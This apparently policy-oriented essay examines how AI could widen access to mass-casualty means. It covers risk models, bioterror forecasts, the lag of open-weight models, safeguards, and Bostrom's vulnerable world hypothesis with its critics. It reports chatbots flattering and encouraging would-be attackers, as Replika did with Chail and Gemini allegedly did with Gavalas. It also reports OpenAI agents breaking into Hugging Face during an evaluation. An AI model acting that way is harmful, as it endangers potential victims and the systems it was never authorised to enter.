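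So far, the best evidence that AI changed an outcome is testimony from people such as former Boko Haram members. The small number of deaths is the strongest evidence against this. Neither is strong evidence, and both concern ordinary weapons, for which good information was already easy to find. These cases don't show that AI will never matter much, because it could add more to a biological or chemical attack, where the information is harder to find and understand.

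### Chatbots and the wish to kill

AI might also affect whether someone wants to attack. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had told Sarai, a chatbot he had created with the companion app Replika, that his purpose was to assassinate her. According to ICCT, the chatbot replied, "That's very wise." When he asked whether he would be able to do it, it told him he would.

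Sarai encouraged Chail, but it probably didn't give him the idea. Prosecutors said he had earlier applied for military and police jobs, hoping to get close to the royal family. A friend who heard the same plan might have argued with him or called the police. The chatbot did neither, and it was available whenever he wanted reassurance.

The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in 2025, makes a more serious but unproven claim in a lawsuit against Google. The family alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini drew him into a delusion and encouraged him to plan a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. The attack never took place. Google says that Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

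GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, published an analysis arguing that a general-purpose chatbot can shape a person's grievances and intentions even if no extremist is using it to recruit. The analysis discusses several attacks from 2025 and 2026, including the Las Vegas explosion, Bartkus's bombing in Palm Springs and a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland. If this is right, investigators who watch only extremist forums and known recruiters will miss some people, because chatbot conversations are private.

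But we can't tell from these cases how often chatbots cause violence. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and young men use them a lot. If half of all young men talk to one regularly, about half of young male attackers will have done so even if it had no effect on them. People who are isolated or deluded may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so their isolation or delusion could explain both the conversations and the violence. The boy who carried out the stabbing in Finland wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", according to The Korea Times, and people killed for attention long before chatbots existed.

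Chatbots can also change people's minds for the better. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model that argued against it. The participants' belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But they had agreed to take part in a study, while someone planning an attack might choose a chatbot that agrees with him.

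The concern for human extinction is that a chatbot might agree with someone who thinks everybody should die. Torres suspected that people with private grievances or delusions were the largest group of potential omnicidal agents, and a flattering chatbot seems most likely to affect these same people. None of these cases shows a chatbot doing this, though. Chail wanted to kill one person. Bartkus seems to have wanted humanity to end, but people on antinatalist forums were discussing similar ideas years before chatbots became popular.

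A conversation with a company's chatbot also leaves a record, which could make an attack easier to prevent. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account linked to Jesse Van Rootselaar because of concerns about violent activity, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed eight people at her home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said it hadn't told the police because it had seen no sign of an imminent attack, and the family of a girl who was gravely injured is suing the company. Reporting every user who writes about violence would overwhelm the police with reports about novelists, gamers and people who were only angry, but reporting only those who seem about to act will miss some who are still deciding.

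## How does the risk grow as more people gain the means?

When more people gain the means to cause a catastrophe, the risk at first grows almost in proportion to their number, even if the newcomers are as peaceful as everyone else. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote Martin Rees's image of "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine", where one person's irrational act or mistake could kill everybody. How fast the risk grows depends on how often someone would use these means, deliberately or by mistake, and how often that would cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows either number well.

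### A simple model

Suppose *n* agents have the means to attempt a catastrophe. Each has a chance *p* of trying in any given year, and each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding. One agent's chance of causing the catastrophe that year is *p* times *s*, so the chance that this agent doesn't cause it is 1 − ps. If the agents act independently, the chance that none of them causes it is (1 − ps) multiplied by itself *n* times. The yearly risk is the remainder:

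yearly risk = 1 − (1 − ps)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−nps)

The approximation is very close when ps is small. The product nps is the average number of successful attempts per year.

The table uses a *p* of one in a million and an *s* of 1 per cent. Both inputs are illustrative, not estimates.

| Capable agents | Average attempts per year | Yearly risk | Years until the total risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
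| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01% | About 6,900 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1% | About 69 |
| 10 million | 10 | 9.5% | About 7 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | More than 99.99% | Less than 0.1 |

People in the bottom row are no more violent or skilled than people in the top row. In every row, one person in a million makes an attempt in a given year.

The result also depends on what counts as success. If 1 per cent of attempts kill 100,000 people, the share that kill everyone must be far smaller, and might be zero. If only one in 10,000 successful attacks led to extinction, ten million capable agents would create a yearly extinction risk of 0.001 per cent, not 9.5 per cent.

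Bostrom points out that the more destructive a single attack is, the more difficult it can be to carry out while still leaving the world vulnerable. One attack that killed 1.2 billion people would reach his threshold for civilizational devastation. An attacker whose weapon killed a million people at a time would have to succeed 1,200 times, and governments would presumably respond long before the last attack. The formula gives the chance of at least one success, so it suits weapons that could reach the threshold in one attack much better than weapons that would need many.

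We can include accidents by adding to ps each agent's yearly chance of causing one. Risk similarly grows with the number of agents in the unilateralist's curse, where the most optimistic of many well-meaning agents decides for everyone.

### Ability, motive and accomplices

The simple model uses the same *p* for everyone. If groups differ, nps has to be calculated for each group and then added up. Amodei thinks that people able to cause mass death are unusually unlikely to want it. Suppose 10,000 experts each have a one-in-ten-million chance of trying, and AI then gives the means to ten million other people who each have a one-in-a-million chance. The newcomers would add 10,000 times as much risk as the experts, although there are only 1,000 times as many of them.

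In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, assumes nearly the opposite. He estimates the risk that a "lone wolf" will deliberately cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He counts groups of up to five people as lone wolves if they don't take orders from a state or a terrorist organization. He assumes that a person with a doctorate in laboratory biology has a 0.3-in-a-million chance of trying each year, compared with 0.03 in a million for a science or engineering graduate and 0.01 in a million for anyone else. He argues that biologists are more likely to think of such an attack, and that people are more willing to start a project they expect to take three months with a 20 per cent chance of success than one they expect to take a year with a 1 per cent chance.

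The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei is discussing who wants mass murder, while Righetti is estimating who would put at least a month's work into it. Biologists could be less likely than other people to want it but more likely to act if they did. The difference between the views still affects the forecast. In Righetti's main AI scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he thinks rarely try, even after he allows for AI by doubling their chance of trying.

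A plot may also need more than one willing person. With ten million capable people and a *p* of one in a million, ten people a year would be willing to attack. If each needed one accomplice and could approach 100 others at random, each would have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding someone willing. The yearly risk would fall from 9.5 per cent to 0.001 per cent.

But people look for accomplices where their motive is more common. On a forum where one member in a hundred shared the motive, someone who sounded out 100 members would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one willing accomplice, and the yearly risk would be about 6 per cent. Anyone they approach could also inform the authorities, as recruits to the extremist group RISE did in 1972 before it could attack.

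An AI system that could replace the accomplice would remove this protection. In the example with random contacts, it would raise the risk from 0.001 per cent back to 9.5 per cent without making anyone more violent or any attempt more likely to succeed.

### Attempts that aren't independent

One attack can inspire another. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that some studies find copycat effects after suicides and public shootings. If this happened with a much more destructive weapon, attempts would come in clusters, and a *p* calculated from quiet years would be too low for years with a cluster. But Covid-19 doesn't seem to have made the Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons, so publicity doesn't always have this effect.

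Attempts can also share an obstacle. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the necessary weapon is possible with existing knowledge. If it is possible, each attempt has a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding, and if it isn't, they all fail. The average *s* is still 1 per cent, and the yearly risk from ten million agents falls only slightly, from 9.5 to about 9 per cent. But the risk from a billion agents falls from near certainty to 40 per cent, because more attempts don't add risk if none of them can work. A year without a catastrophe would also lower the estimated risk for later years, which it doesn't do in the simple model.

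Finally, *s* can fall as defences improve. To keep the yearly risk at 0.01 per cent while the number of capable people grew from ten thousand to ten million, defenders would have to cut *s* from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent.

### What AI could change

AI could raise *n* by giving more people the necessary knowledge, *s* by catching mistakes that would otherwise ruin an attempt, and *p* by encouraging someone who already wants to attack or by making the project look feasible. It could also reduce the number of accomplices a plot needs. If AI doubled *n*, *p* and *s* and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would rise about eightfold, as long as the risk stayed small.

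AI could also lower some of these numbers. A chatbot might talk someone out of violence, which would reduce *p*. A company that refuses dangerous requests gives fewer people the means, and a company that notices a plot and warns the police reduces the chance that the plot succeeds.

An experiment usually measures only part of this. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, is evidence about *n* or *s*, depending on who counts as capable. Anyone using its result in the model must avoid counting the same improvement in both. The trial can't show whether AI makes people more willing to attack or lets them act without accomplices, so even if it found no uplift, AI could still increase the risk in either of those ways.

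### How common is the wish to kill everyone?

David Althaus, who has studied malevolent rulers, writes that he knows of no quantitative estimates of omnicidal actors. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect at least a handful worldwide. If there were eight, and AI gave the means to ten million people at random, the chance that any of the eight would be among them would be only about 1 per cent. But the number could be higher, since Kallenborn and Ackerman give "at least a handful" as a minimum and they don't try to estimate the total.

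Righetti looks for comparable behaviour instead. His comparisons give very different rates.

| Behaviour | People per million per year |
|---|---|
| Homicide in the United States | 50 to 80 |
| Plots to kill a US president | About 0.1 |
| Science graduates seeking a biological weapon who might have chosen an epidemic | About 0.01 |
| Acting violently on a belief that might favour an epidemic | 0.00002 to 0.01 |

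The presidential figure looks too high. Righetti counts about 32 plots in 400 million person-years, but the United States has had nearly 20 billion person-years since the Second World War. Across the whole population, 32 plots would be about 0.002 per million people a year, though he may have had a narrower group in mind. The graduate figure depends on about two cases in 30 years and a judgement that those two people might have used a contagious disease if they could have.

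Murder-suicides by airline pilots are a useful comparison because pilots already have the means to kill many people. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. If we roughly guess that there have been about six such crashes in 40 years and that airlines have employed 200,000 pilots on average, the rate is 0.75 per million pilots a year. This is close to the illustrative *p* of one in a million, but these pilots killed the people on board, and none is known to have wanted humanity to end. Airlines also screen their pilots and usually put two in the cockpit.

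Documented attempts at mass extermination, such as those by RISE and Aum Shinrikyo, are too few to estimate how often they occur, and neither group strictly aimed to kill everyone. Terrorism data mostly covers people with other motives.

Official records miss some attempts too. Righetti finds about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the public record misses at least 29 of every 30 cases. But specialists who spend their careers looking for such people may overestimate how many there are.

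Even a complete record of past attempts wouldn't be enough to determine *p*. The model depends on how often people would try once they had the means, but nearly everyone in the record lacked them. Some may have given up on mass killing because it looked impossible, while others may have talked about it freely because they would never have to decide whether to do it.

This uncertainty greatly affects the result. With ten million capable people and an *s* of 1 per cent, a *p* of one in a million gives a yearly risk of 9.5 per cent. Righetti's graduate figure of 0.01 per million gives 0.1 per cent, and the lowest figure in his table gives 0.0002 per cent. People could therefore disagree about whether the risk is alarming or negligible solely because they estimate *p* differently.

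### Pinker's argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that *p* and *s* are both low. In 2017 he accepted a $400 bet that Martin Rees had offered years earlier on the Long Bets website. Rees had predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The two men describe their arguments in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021).

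Pinker gave several reasons to expect that Rees would lose:

- Very few people are eager for senseless destruction. If they were common, every city would have bombings and sabotage every day.
- Only a fraction of those few have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to make an unusually dangerous pathogen.
- Mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to defeat complicated plots.
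- When an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, the odds are against it.
- People treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive, which distorts predictions.

Attack records support his point about incompetence. According to figures Righetti collected, only about a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe and 11 per cent of those in the United States killed anyone. Only two of the 32 plots against US presidents injured their target. Studies of lone attackers found that between 21 and 76 per cent gave away something about their plans beforehand.

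Pinker's argument is weaker as a prediction about AI. He multiplied a small number of willing people by the small fraction with the necessary skill, and AI might increase that fraction. A record from years when few people had the means is also weak evidence of what will happen when many have them. His point about complicated plots would still apply unless AI also simplified the plots.

Pinker has documented long-term declines in violence. Schneier replies in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017) that technology lets a single attacker cause more destruction than ever before. Both trends can be real. If people became half as likely to attempt mass murder but ten times as many had the means, attempts would still rise fivefold. Rees accepts that a successful plot is unlikely, but argues that even one would be too many if its damage spread around the world.

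### How the bet turned out

Covid-19 caused far more than the million casualties in Rees's prediction, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. In January 2021 most experts thought the virus had passed to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed not to settle until the evidence was clearer.

According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. In December 2024 Ridley found that none of the 11 had said so, and he expected Pinker to win. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) wrote that month that winning wouldn't resolve the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so he expected to win the bet even though he thought Rees was probably right.

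We can therefore learn little from the outcome about how common dangerous people are. If the virus did leak from a laboratory, professionals released it by mistake. If it didn't, four years without a qualifying event is weak evidence that dangerous people are rare, because Pinker would have had a 96 per cent chance of winning at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and a 66 per cent chance at a yearly risk of 10 per cent.

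### Sotos's model of civilization's lifetime

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses nearly the same formula to estimate how long a civilization can last once many of its members could end it. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control the means, and *P* is each one's yearly chance of using them, on purpose or by mistake. Sotos assumes that every use succeeds, so *P* replaces *ps*. The median lifetime in years is about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*).

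Sotos, a physician, is trying to explain why nobody has detected signals from other civilizations. In his model, a civilization ends when it can no longer communicate across interstellar space. That could happen while billions of people were still alive, and he doesn't model whether they would recover. So his figures estimate how long advanced technology lasts, not how long the human species survives.

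He puts *E* at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how far biotechnology might raise it, he counted people who had published scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found more than 1.5 million names, about 180,000 of them on at least five articles. If a future discovery gave those 180,000 people the means, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using them, the median lifetime would be about 39 years. At one in a billion, it would be about 3,900 years.

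The risk in the near future can be serious even when the median time until civilization ends is long. With 10,000 capable people and a *P* of one in ten million, the median is about 700 years, but there is a 1 per cent chance that civilization ends within the first ten. If *E* grew by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years would fall to about 190.

The article count is a poor measure of ability, because writing about genetic techniques doesn't show that someone could end civilization with them. Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, and that some authors publish under several names. The technique he imagines doesn't exist, and his values for *P* are assumptions. The model is more useful for showing how low *P* would have to be. If a million hospital workers had the means, for example, each one's yearly chance of using them would have to stay below one in a billion to keep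 the ten-year risk under 1 per cent. Sotos thinks human nature may make that impossible.

He also claims that letting *P* vary around the same average would shorten the civilization lifetimes he calculates. That is true if some people are more dangerous than others, most obviously if one of them is certain to attack, but false if the average itself is uncertain. If *P* were equally likely to be zero or twice his estimate, a civilization would have at least an even chance of surviving this danger indefinitely.

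Sotos compares his model with one that Cooper published in 2013. Cooper assumed that a population of 10 billion grows by 2 per cent a year and that each person has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of releasing something that kills about half of everyone. The population took an average of 8,000 years to fall below 4,000, which Cooper counted as extinction. These assumptions imply about 1,000 releases in the first year, so civilization would collapse almost at once. The species presumably lasts so much longer because each attack also leaves fewer people who could carry out another. If many people had the means to kill half of humanity, civilization could therefore end quickly, but extinction could still take thousands of years.

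### Forecasts of AI-related epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey in which 46 experts and 22 leading general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3 per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

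Most of the forecasters didn't expect AI to pass human performance on that test until after 2030, but it already had, according to a TIME report that Wish Pittsburgh reposted. So part of the condition for the higher estimate had been met before they made it. This doesn't mean the risk was already 1.5 per cent, because that estimate also depended on other conditions.

The institute also looked at how forecasters reacted to the later laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues asked a partly different question, about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast fell from 0.3 per cent before the trial's results to 0.2 per cent afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their forecasts, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged.

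Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how their estimates would change if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median forecast rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, a little more than double. If novices had been the source of all the risk and had faced no other obstacles, it should have risen about fivefold. The forecasters apparently thought that much of the danger came from other people, including professionals who might have accidents, or that novices would still face other obstacles. They expected 11 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2030 trial, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress before.

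Righetti's figures cover fewer causes but include smaller epidemics. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work and gave slightly lower median estimates, rising from 0.1 per cent a year today to 0.6 per cent in his main AI scenario. That scenario assumes that AI enables an additional 10 per cent of science graduates to complete the laboratory work and helps people write satisfactory attack plans. The trial with novices found no gain near that size, although its participants, tasks and models were different.

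| Source | What the figure covers | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | An epidemic that people cause and that kills more than 100,000 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI |
| Parry and colleagues | An outbreak that people cause, including by accident, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage | 0.3% before the trial, 0.2% after |
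| Righetti | A deliberate epidemic by one to five people, with more than 10,000 deaths | 0.15%, or 1% with more capable AI |

The medians are closer together than the individual forecasts. Before the trial, the middle half of Parry and colleagues' respondents gave answers from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Righetti's 90 per cent range for his AI scenario runs from 0.15 to about 13 per cent.

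None of these figures is a forecast of extinction. A yearly risk of 0.3 per cent adds up to about 26 per cent over a century, while the experts in the institute's extinction tournament gave a median of 1 per cent for extinction by engineered pathogens by 2100. The two questions differ, and the gap makes sense because an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000. Righetti assumes that the kind of epidemic he studies would kill 2.5 million people on average, and he notes that much of the average in past data comes from a small chance of more than 100 million deaths. Even 100 million deaths would be just over 1 per cent of the world's population.

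## How fast does dangerous capability spread, and can defences keep up?

An AI ability that only a few companies control today will probably be available to anyone within a year. In 2026 the best open-weight models were usually between two and seven months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. That delay often gives defenders enough time to fix vulnerable software, but far too little to develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people.

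### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at about three months.

Cyber skills seem to spread more slowly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July, reports a lag of four to seven months. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

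AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag appeared to be shrinking. But in October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used different tests and put GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers also found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, to be far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. It isn't clear that the cyber gap is still closing.

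*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures for general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the start of December, matched a closed Anthropic model that came out 64 days before it. The strongest American open-weight model was 175 days behind when it came out. The shorter gap matters more to defenders, because an attacker can download a model from any country.

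Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that most people who have a copy couldn't run it. They could rent the hardware, but that costs money and leaves a record. Someone who wants to run a model privately at home has to wait longer for the same capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed ones within a year.

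The price of using AI also falls quickly. Three years ago, it cost about $20 to process a million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. It now costs about $0.40, according to Mozilla figures in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. That is a fall of about 73 per cent a year. Open-weight models can be even cheaper. AISI paid $12.50 per task for a closed model and estimated $0.28 per task for an open-weight model released five months later, on cyber tasks that both models always solved.

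Cheap models matter most where an attacker can keep trying until something works, as in a cyberattack. They help little with a biological attack, because the attacker would still have to pay for a laboratory.

### Why the lag is the defenders' time

While a dangerous ability exists only in closed models, their developers can refuse requests, watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the models. AISI points out that these options disappear permanently once an open-weight model has the same ability. Defenders therefore need to finish most of their work before then.

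Suppose a company discovers a new ability in a model two months before releasing it, and open-weight models match that ability four months after the release. If the company warns defenders at once, they have six months to prepare. That is enough time for a software fix that takes one month to write and two months to reach users, but a vaccine that takes 11 months would arrive five months too late.

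Defenders could count on six months at most, because some attackers won't wait for an open-weight model. A state may have its own model or steal one, and some people will misuse a closed model despite its safeguards. The average lag is also a poor guide to the next release. AISI warned that its figures didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

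The lag could be quite different in biology. AISI says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities, and a general index mixes many skills that have nothing to do with viruses. The lag would be longer if the developers of open-weight models left dangerous material out of their training data. But it could be zero for specialised models that learn from genetic sequences, because some of these have been open from the start. If one of them gained a dangerous ability, defenders would have had no earlier closed version to learn from. One such open model is Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data.

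Equal test scores also do not mean equal danger in practice. The best closed models of mid-2025 gave novices little or no help in a laboratory, so an open-weight model that matched them would presumably not have helped much either.

### Five ways to keep the means scarce

Governments and companies can restrict the models, the knowledge they contain, or the physical things an attacker would need. Each measure works against only some agents.

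| Measure | Whom it hinders most | Whom it misses | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting release of the strongest models | Loners and small groups, for some months | States with their own models, thieves, approved users | Mostly the developer's choice |
| Safeguards on hosted models | Impulsive or inexperienced users | Anyone who runs an open-weight model | Mostly voluntary in the US; EU law requires developers to reduce serious risks |
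| Removing dangerous knowledge from training data | Novices who depend on what the model knows | Experts, and groups with their own documents | Voluntary |
| Screening DNA orders | People with no legitimate laboratory | Insiders, states, customers of firms that don't screen | Patchy, with much of it voluntary |
| Controlling materials | Private groups that want nuclear weapons | States, and people with authorized access | Binding treaties, weakest for biology |

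*Restricted release* gives defenders more time but doesn't make anything permanently safe. In the United States, a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk, but it doesn't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That omission is odd because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but it lets them decide what to release. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to assess and reduce serious risks, though it doesn't tell them to restrict access.

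*Safeguards on hosted models*, such as refusals and monitoring, probably work best against loners, who have no colleagues to turn to and may give up after a refusal. An organized group can use an open-weight model instead. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block offensive cyber work when the British and American testers tried the model, according to The Decoder.

*Removing knowledge from the training data* is the only one of the AI measures that can keep working after someone downloads the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove material about biological threats. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered text, but did as well on unrelated tests. They were also much harder to retrain for harmful purposes than models with ordinary safeguards. But they could still use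 dangerous information that a user gave them. The models were small, at about 7 billion parameters, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

*Screening DNA orders* works even if the attacker has an excellent AI model. A company that makes DNA compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Many large companies do this voluntarily, but an attacker can look for a company that doesn't. A 2024 US framework required buyers with federal research funding to use companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

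Screening also depends on software that needs updating. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers described a weakness they had found in it, after working with DNA companies on a fix. Bostrom suggests going further and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA as a service, so that people don't buy their own machines.

*Control of materials* has the strongest legal basis. International inspectors check nuclear material and chemical plants, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors. Even with them, dangerous organisms would be harder to control than enriched uranium because they occur in nature and multiply.

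These measures can also reduce accidents by limiting how many people handle dangerous things. But qualified professionals would mostly still have access, so the measures would do little to prevent accidents in legitimate laboratories.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis implies that such partial measures may not be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people can't put a ball back. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

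That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking even the laws that almost everyone supports.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries think their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few of them (the apocalyptic residual) would destroy civilization.

A weapon as easy to make as the imaginary kitchen-table nuclear bomb would be dangerous because of the first and third features, while a technology that rewarded whichever state attacked first would be dangerous because of the second.

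In principle, the world could escape by changing any of the three features, or by halting dangerous research. Bostrom doubts that anyone could halt research everywhere, or change people's motives so much that nobody dangerous remained. He concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require far more effective preventive policing and global governance. If ten people a year attempted attacks that would each devastate civilization unless stopped, the police would have to stop all but one attempt in 10,000 to keep the yearly risk down to 0.1 per cent. Every country would need police this good, because a single attack from a lax country could devastate civilization.

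Bostrom describes a possible surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that sends encrypted video and sound to computers. If the software detects something suspicious, an official looks at the recording and decides whether to send the police. He estimated that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world income. In some scenarios, the system would have to exist before anyone invented the dangerous technology, because afterwards there wouldn't be time to build it.

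He doesn't recommend that governments build it now. He considers the hypothesis an open question, thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and accepts that surveillance and world government have serious dangers of their own.

### Hanson's and Nielsen's criticisms

The economist Robin Hanson objects to more governance as the remedy. Responding to a draft of the paper in 2018, he observed that Bostrom's work consistently points to future problems that more governance could help with. But governance can also cause disasters. In another post that year, *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, Hanson compares a government to a person with changing moods. People survive dark moods partly because their minds are divided, and the part that wants to die rarely wins. Likewise, a world of many governments can survive a terrible decision by one of them, while a single world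 government would have to avoid such decisions for as long as it lasted.

This is a strong argument against putting one authority in charge of everything, which would also risk permanent tyranny. The argument is weaker against narrower kinds of global governance. For example, countries could agree to screen DNA orders without giving anyone the power to make a fatal decision for all of them.

The physicist Michael Nielsen is more sympathetic. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He imagines a range of positions between the two. For most of his life he assumed that the world was friendly, but he now doubts that scientists should pursue open, aggressive research forever.

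Nielsen's most useful correction is that a world's vulnerability depends on more than physics. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems fight it. If Nielsen is right, people might be able to turn a black ball into a grey one by preparing for it, without watching everyone all the time.

He also disputes a common reason for optimism, that if a simple recipe for disaster existed, someone or something would have stumbled on it by now. Only a tiny part of what is possible ever happens by chance, but a person who understands the science can search for the dangerous part. Physicists found the nuclear bomb that way within a few decades, though chance hadn't produced one in billions of years.

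Nielsen hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance". A small existing example might be DNA screening software that can check an order without revealing its contents to whoever runs the check. Such software monitors far less than a camera worn by every person would.

Another weakness of the hypothesis is that no number of safe years could refute it, because it is a claim that a devastating set of capabilities will arrive "at some point". Someone could accept it and still think those capabilities are centuries away. If they are, building the surveillance now would bring forward the dangers of tyranny for little benefit.

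### The case for letting the technology spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against limiting who has powerful AI, which they call "nonproliferation", in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments should instead aim for resilience, society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents and recover from them.

Their first objection is that enforcement has to become harsher every year to have the same effect, because more people can build or run such a model as the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls. The restrictions would also leave the world dependent on a few companies. If everyone used the same handful of models, one flaw or theft could affect everybody at once, and outside researchers would have less chance to find the flaw first.

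They also argue that a model is usually the wrong place to stop an attack, because it has too little information about what its user is doing. A user's request for a polite email doesn't show whether they will attach something malicious, but the recipient's email provider can scan the attachment. A defence like this works whether the attacker used an open-weight model, a closed one or none.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software, clean indoor air and early detection of disease. Where defence is easy, he argues, people can protect themselves without submitting to a powerful ruler. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer. If he is right, defensive technology, unlike surveillance, could reduce the danger from omnicidal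 loners without giving a would-be dictator new tools.

An incident in July 2026 supports part of this case. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a cyber evaluation, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, told The Next Web that this overstates the benefit, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

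In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested that, besides building defences, the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. Nielsen points out that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make defensive technology profitable. Clean air in a station, for example, protects everyone who passes through, including people who didn't pay for it, so companies supply too little of it.

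### More investment can help attackers first and defenders later

AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more in the same technology, the extra investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

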